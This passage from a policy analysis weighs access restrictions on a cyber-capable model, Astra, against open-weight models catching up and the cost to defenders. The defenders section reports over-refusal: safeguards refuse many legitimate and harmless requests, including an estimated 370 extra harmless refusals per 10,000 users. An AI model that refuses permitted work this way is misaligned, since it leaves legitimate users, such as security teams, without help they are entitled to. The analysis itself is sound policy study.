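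Attackers can also try to obtain a trusted account. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to use stronger account security. The risk is likely to grow with the number of members. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that an earlier version of the programme was expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If the completion rates for exploits applied to attackers, and 10% of them got trusted access to Astra, their average rate would be 11.4% instead of 2.4%.

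It is also unclear how much the restriction protects the best-defended systems. In OpenAI's assessments, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, so both results could be right.

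None of this measures whether attackers caused less harm. Investigators could help by recording which models attackers used in real cases, and whether people OpenAI had blocked moved to other products. Until such evidence exists, the 2.4% measures the product's behaviour under test, so an analyst should not multiply last year's cyber losses by it.

### How long before open-weight models catch up?

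The restriction on Astra will lose much of its value if an open-weight model with similar abilities becomes available. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

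On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro to one released five months earlier. The lag was longer on a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models of its time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

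If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an illustration, since AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, another leading model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks.

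The true lag could also be shorter than AISI's estimate, because AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models with special scaffolds or training, as an attacker might. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For attacks that allow many attempts, a cheaper model might become a practical substitute before it matches the best closed model on a single attempt.

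How long a restriction remains effective can greatly change an annual risk estimate. Suppose that a restriction cuts the risk in the four-rate example to 7.6%, but that everyone it blocks finds an equivalent once an open-weight model catches up, which returns the risk to 18.8%. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, the average risk is 15.1% if the open-weight model takes four months to catch up and 12.3% if it takes seven, both well above the 7.6% estimated while the restriction works.

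A temporary restriction can still have a lasting benefit, but it only postpones the attacks if nobody repairs anything in the meantime. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If 1,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw and 600 repair it during the lag, those 600 remain protected from that flaw after attackers get a capable open-weight model.

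### The cost to defenders and other users

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, because the surest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, even work that appeared unrelated to cybersecurity.

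A restriction that also blocks defenders can make attacks more likely to succeed. In the example where 40% of people still have tools, the restriction lowered the risk from 18.8% to 13.2%. If it also slowed repairs so much that attackers with tools succeeded 35% of the time instead of 30%, the risk would be 15.2%. If they succeeded 44% of the time, the risk would return to 18.8%. An estimate that leaves out defenders will therefore tend to overstate the restriction's benefit.

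OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* argues that trusted defenders everywhere should get advanced models before attackers use them at scale. This is a sensible aim for a restriction that may last only months. It also suits OpenAI's business, since Fortune reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Large companies with established security teams may get approval more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone, although that volunteer's fixes could protect millions of people.

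Biology tests give a rough idea of how many more harmless requests are refused when safeguards are stricter. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were meant to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests they allowed was 95.3%, down from 99%. At these rates, if 10,000 people each sent one request and ten of the requests were harmful, Astra would refuse one or two more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 370 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if each harmful answer carried a real chance of mass deaths, but not if the information was easy to find elsewhere or the attacker could simply ask again.

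### Revocable access and irreversible release

A developer that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards, ban accounts or withdraw a feature when it learns of a new danger. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as AISI points out.

In a hypothetical case, a model causes $10 million of expected harm in its first year. At the end of that year, somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the expected harm to $40 million a year. If the developer hosts the model and restores the old level of risk after a month, the total over three years is $32.5 million. If the weights are public and no other defence improves, the total is $90 million. An evaluation that covers only the first year would miss this difference, because the expected harm that year is the same for both forms of release.

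Revocable access has limits too. The developer has to notice the misuse, and withdrawing the model does not undo an attack or erase an exploit that someone has already saved. Withdrawal also does little if attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model. In the invented case, harm from the hosted model would fall as planned, but total harm could still approach $90 million because the attackers would use the scaffold with the open-weight model.

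AISI notes that legitimate users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that its provider cannot change or withdraw. A hospital's security team, for example, could keep using one even if a company decided that the team's requests looked suspicious. When attackers already have a close equivalent, a new open-weight release may add little risk, and these benefits may outweigh that risk. The case for keeping weights private is strongest when a model is well ahead of every open-weight alternative, because attackers then cannot easily find a substitute.
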